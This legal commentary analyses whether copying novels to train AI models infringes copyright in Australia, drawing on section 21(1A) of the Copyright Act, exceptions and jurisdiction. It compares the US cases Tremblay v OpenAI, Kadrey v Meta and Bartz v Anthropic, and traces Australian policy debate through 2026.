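Wojciechowski and Simone's article is about image generators, but the downloading step is the same for a novel. Under section 21(1A) of the Copyright Act, anyone who converts a work into digital form has reproduced it, and section 10(1) covers any form of storage, "visible or not". The company in Melbourne has therefore copied the whole book. Wojciechowski and Simone concluded that downloading works in this way without permission would likely infringe.

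Financial loss is not an element of copyright infringement, but it matters when the court decides what the company owes. An Australian court can order an infringer to stop, and can award either damages or the infringer's profits. A novelist who lost only the royalty on one electronic book might win and receive very little, unless the infringement was flagrant enough for the court to add extra damages. Thampapillai's point makes more sense as a warning about small awards than as a statement of what the authors had to prove.

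American law is similar here. In Tremblay's case, the US District Court for the Northern District of California gave two requirements for infringement in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part the Motions to Dismiss* (2024): the author owns a valid copyright, and the defendant copied aspects of the work. The judge considered economic injury only for a separate claim of unfair competition under state law, and found it speculative.

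Loss matters much more when an American company pleads fair use, because the court then considers the effect on the market. In *Kadrey v Meta* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta but suggested that the authors could have done well with more evidence of "market dilution", the theory that AI would flood the market with competing books. Thampapillai had called a similar threat the real danger two years earlier, though he did not connect it to fair use. Another judge in the same court, William Alsup, rejected the dilution theory that month, so its value to authors is uncertain.

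### Ideas, and what a model takes from a book

Thampapillai was right about the summaries in the original complaint. The judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, dismissed a claim that rested on every ChatGPT output being an infringing work, because the authors had not alleged that any particular output resembled their books. But the claim that OpenAI directly infringed copyright by copying the books for training doesn't depend on whether the summaries resemble the books, and OpenAI did not ask her to dismiss it.

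He also suggested that "much the same logic" about ideas being free to use should apply to language models. Wojciechowski and Simone developed a stronger version of this argument. They argued that a company training a model wants statistical patterns, and that no person reads the book in the process. They proposed that courts interpret "reproduction" in light of copyright's purpose, which is to govern how people communicate through creative works, so that this kind of analysis would not count as reproduction. They admitted that this reading might be "a bridge too far for some Australian courts", which have sometimes taken a more technical approach.

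Even if a court accepted that argument, the company would still have to justify downloading the file. Wojciechowski and Simone thought the trained model probably isn't a copy of the works, because it holds numerical weights rather than a library of files. An English court reached a similar conclusion about an image generator in 2025. Some American scholars disagree, since models can memorise some of their training data and reproduce it almost exactly.

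The exceptions are unlikely to save the company in Melbourne:

- Section 43B allows temporary copies that are a necessary part of a technical process, but it doesn't apply if the source was itself an infringing copy.
- Fair dealing for research or study covers the copier's own research. A university team might qualify, but a company copying whole novels for a commercial product almost certainly would not.

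### Companies and overseas servers

In Australian legislation a "person" ordinarily includes a company, so the novelist does not need to identify an individual engineer who infringed. Automation is also a weak defence. Optus, a telecommunications company, ran a service that recorded television programmes when customers pressed a button. Wojciechowski and Simone noted that the Full Federal Court considered in 2012 that both the customer and the company could be making the copy, although the process was wholly automatic. An AI company that chooses which books to download is more directly involved in the copying than Optus was. Thampapillai's concern about the absence of a human is stronger for outputs, where a user's request and the model's workings both contribute to the text.

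The location of training is a much bigger obstacle. Most large models train on servers outside Australia, and Wojciechowski and Simone concluded that Australian copyright law would rarely apply to that copying. The Act restricts the import of articles that would have infringed if the importer had made them in Australia. But Australians use ChatGPT over the internet without importing a physical article, and the model may not contain a copy of the novel anyway. A suit in Sydney over training on American servers would therefore probably fail, as Thampapillai predicted, though his article did not mention location.

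### Whether the lack of fair use helps authors

The absence of fair use in Australia helps the novelist, because fair use is a defence. Once she has shown that the company copied her book, the company needs an exception, and it cannot use the broadest one in American law.

Thampapillai seems to have reasoned in the opposite direction, since his prediction that the claim would fail comes straight after his complaint about fair dealing. More generously, he may have meant that the "base problem" concerned policy, because a judge without a flexible rule cannot weigh the technology's value against authors' interests. That is a reasonable criticism of Australian law, but it is not a reason to expect the authors to lose.

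Newcomb (2023) took the contrary view in *What the New York Times' copyright infringement case means for AI models*. Writing for the law firm Clayton Utz about the newspaper's suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, he predicted "a much easier run for the Times to win" in Australia, because the country has no fair use exception and its fair dealing purposes are too narrow. The newspaper had better evidence than Tremblay, including many outputs nearly identical to its articles, but Newcomb's point about exceptions applies equally to copying novels for training.

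Newcomb has the better argument on the law of exceptions, but his prediction assumes that Australian law governs the copying, which is doubtful for models trained abroad. He and Thampapillai agreed that the lack of fair use was a problem. Newcomb saw it as a barrier to training AI in Australia and thought the country would likely need to reform its law if it wanted an AI industry.

### Tremblay's case since 2023

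Awad left the suit in August 2023, while Tremblay continued. The *Notice of Voluntary Dismissal of Plaintiff Mona Awad* (2023) was without prejudice, so she could sue again. In February 2024 Martínez-Olguín dismissed several of the other claims. In July she dismissed the unfair competition claim because it overlapped with federal copyright law, according to Akin Gump's *Unfair Competition Claims Dismissed from OpenAI Copyright Case* (2024). The direct infringement claim remained.

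OpenAI then asked for all the similar cases to go to one judge in California. Tremblay and most of the other plaintiffs opposed combining them. The US Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Transfer Order* (2025) combined the twelve cases but sent them to Judge Sidney Stein in New York.

Tremblay was among the plaintiffs in the combined complaint by July 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks to Toss Claims it Says Broadened Merged AI Suits* (2025). OpenAI objected that the plaintiffs were now treating ChatGPT's outputs as a separate infringement. According to Loeb & Loeb's *In Re OpenAI Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), Stein let that claim go ahead, holding that a reasonable jury could find the outputs substantially similar to the books. The part of the case that Thampapillai had most reason to doubt is therefore active again, although Stein decided only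 that it could proceed.

In September 2026 both sides asked Stein to rule without a trial. According to Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, the main issue is whether training is fair use, and Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, called the training "profoundly transformative" and argued that licensing content on the scale of the internet is impossible. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, replied that a robust market for AI licences already exists and that knowingly using pirated books should count heavily against fair use. The written arguments were complete by 24 November, according to the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026), but the court had not yet scheduled a hearing.

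### Bartz v Anthropic

The most expensive outcome so far came from a lawsuit that Andrea Bartz and other writers brought against Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, over books it had copied. In June 2025 Judge Alsup held that training on the books and scanning printed books into digital form were both fair use. He compared Anthropic's use of the books to a "reader aspiring to be a writer", which is much like Thampapillai's opening comparison.

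But Anthropic had also downloaded books from pirate websites and allegedly kept them in a permanent, general-purpose library, including some it had decided not to use for training. Alsup declined to rule before trial that this was fair use. He then certified a class of authors whose books came from certain pirate collections, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation*. That is about $3,000 a work, according to Record of Record's *Bartz v. Anthropic fairness hearing*. The payment settles a dispute over pirated copies and does not set a price for training on purchased books.

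Thampapillai had doubted that copying to a database would do authors much harm by itself. He may have been right about the economic loss, since one pirated copy costs an author a few dollars at most. But American courts can award a set sum for each registered work without proof of loss, so a company with a very large library of pirated books faces enormous liability. Australian courts have no equivalent power, so the Sydney novelist could not count on receiving close to $3,000.

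She would have one advantage over the American writers if the company bought her novel and scanned it in Melbourne for training. The scan would be an unauthorised reproduction, and Alsup's reasoning would not help the company because Australia has no fair use exception.

### The policy debate in Australia

Thampapillai wrote in 2023 that Australia was "yet to have the policy debate" about AI and authors, although the Attorney-General had started holding roundtables on copyright that February. The government set up an expert group on copyright and AI that December. In November 2024 a Senate committee referred to "unprecedented theft" of creative work and recommended that AI developers license what they use.

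The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, leaned towards a *text and data mining exception*, a rule that lets people copy works for computer analysis without the owner's permission. It sought views on the idea in August 2025. Creative industries objected, and the government ruled it out that October. The Attorney-General's Department said it would instead examine a paid collective licensing system, in which one body would license many owners' works and pass on the fees.

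By July 2026, AI companies were still pressing for a copyright exemption, with some, including Anthropic, offering billions of dollars of data-centre investment in return, and the governing Labor Party was split, according to *Australia AI copyright fight* (Stanciuc, 2026). That month, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese rejected free use, saying that no company should train AI on Australian work "without the artist's control" (*Albanese pledges to strengthen copyright laws to protect Australian creatives*, AdNews, 2026).

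Within months, leaks suggested that ministers were softening their position and considering legal protection for AI developers that paid into a fund or reached a set number of deals with copyright owners. In October, IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026) described leaked slides in which officials tested opt-outs. An opt-out lets a company use a novelist's book unless she objects, so she has to find out about the scheme and object in time.

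The News/Media Alliance (2026) and other industry groups told Albanese that the proposals were a text and data mining exception "in all but name". That description is too strong for the versions in which companies would pay, because the exception the government rejected would have given authors nothing. But the groups were right that an opt-out is hard to reconcile with Albanese's promise of control, particularly over price. The payment schemes also resemble the Crown's right to use copyright works first and pay later, a right Thampapillai had wanted to restrict in trade or commerce.

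The government had released no draft legislation by 2 November, when the Digital Creators Coalition (2026) listed the options as it understood them: statutory licensing, extended collective licensing and licensing quotas. Extended collective licensing would cover copyright owners who had never joined the licensing body, usually with a right to opt out. Changing the rules on copying in Australia would still not affect most existing models, because their developers copied the books elsewhere. To cover those models, Parliament would have to attach conditions to selling AI services to Australians.
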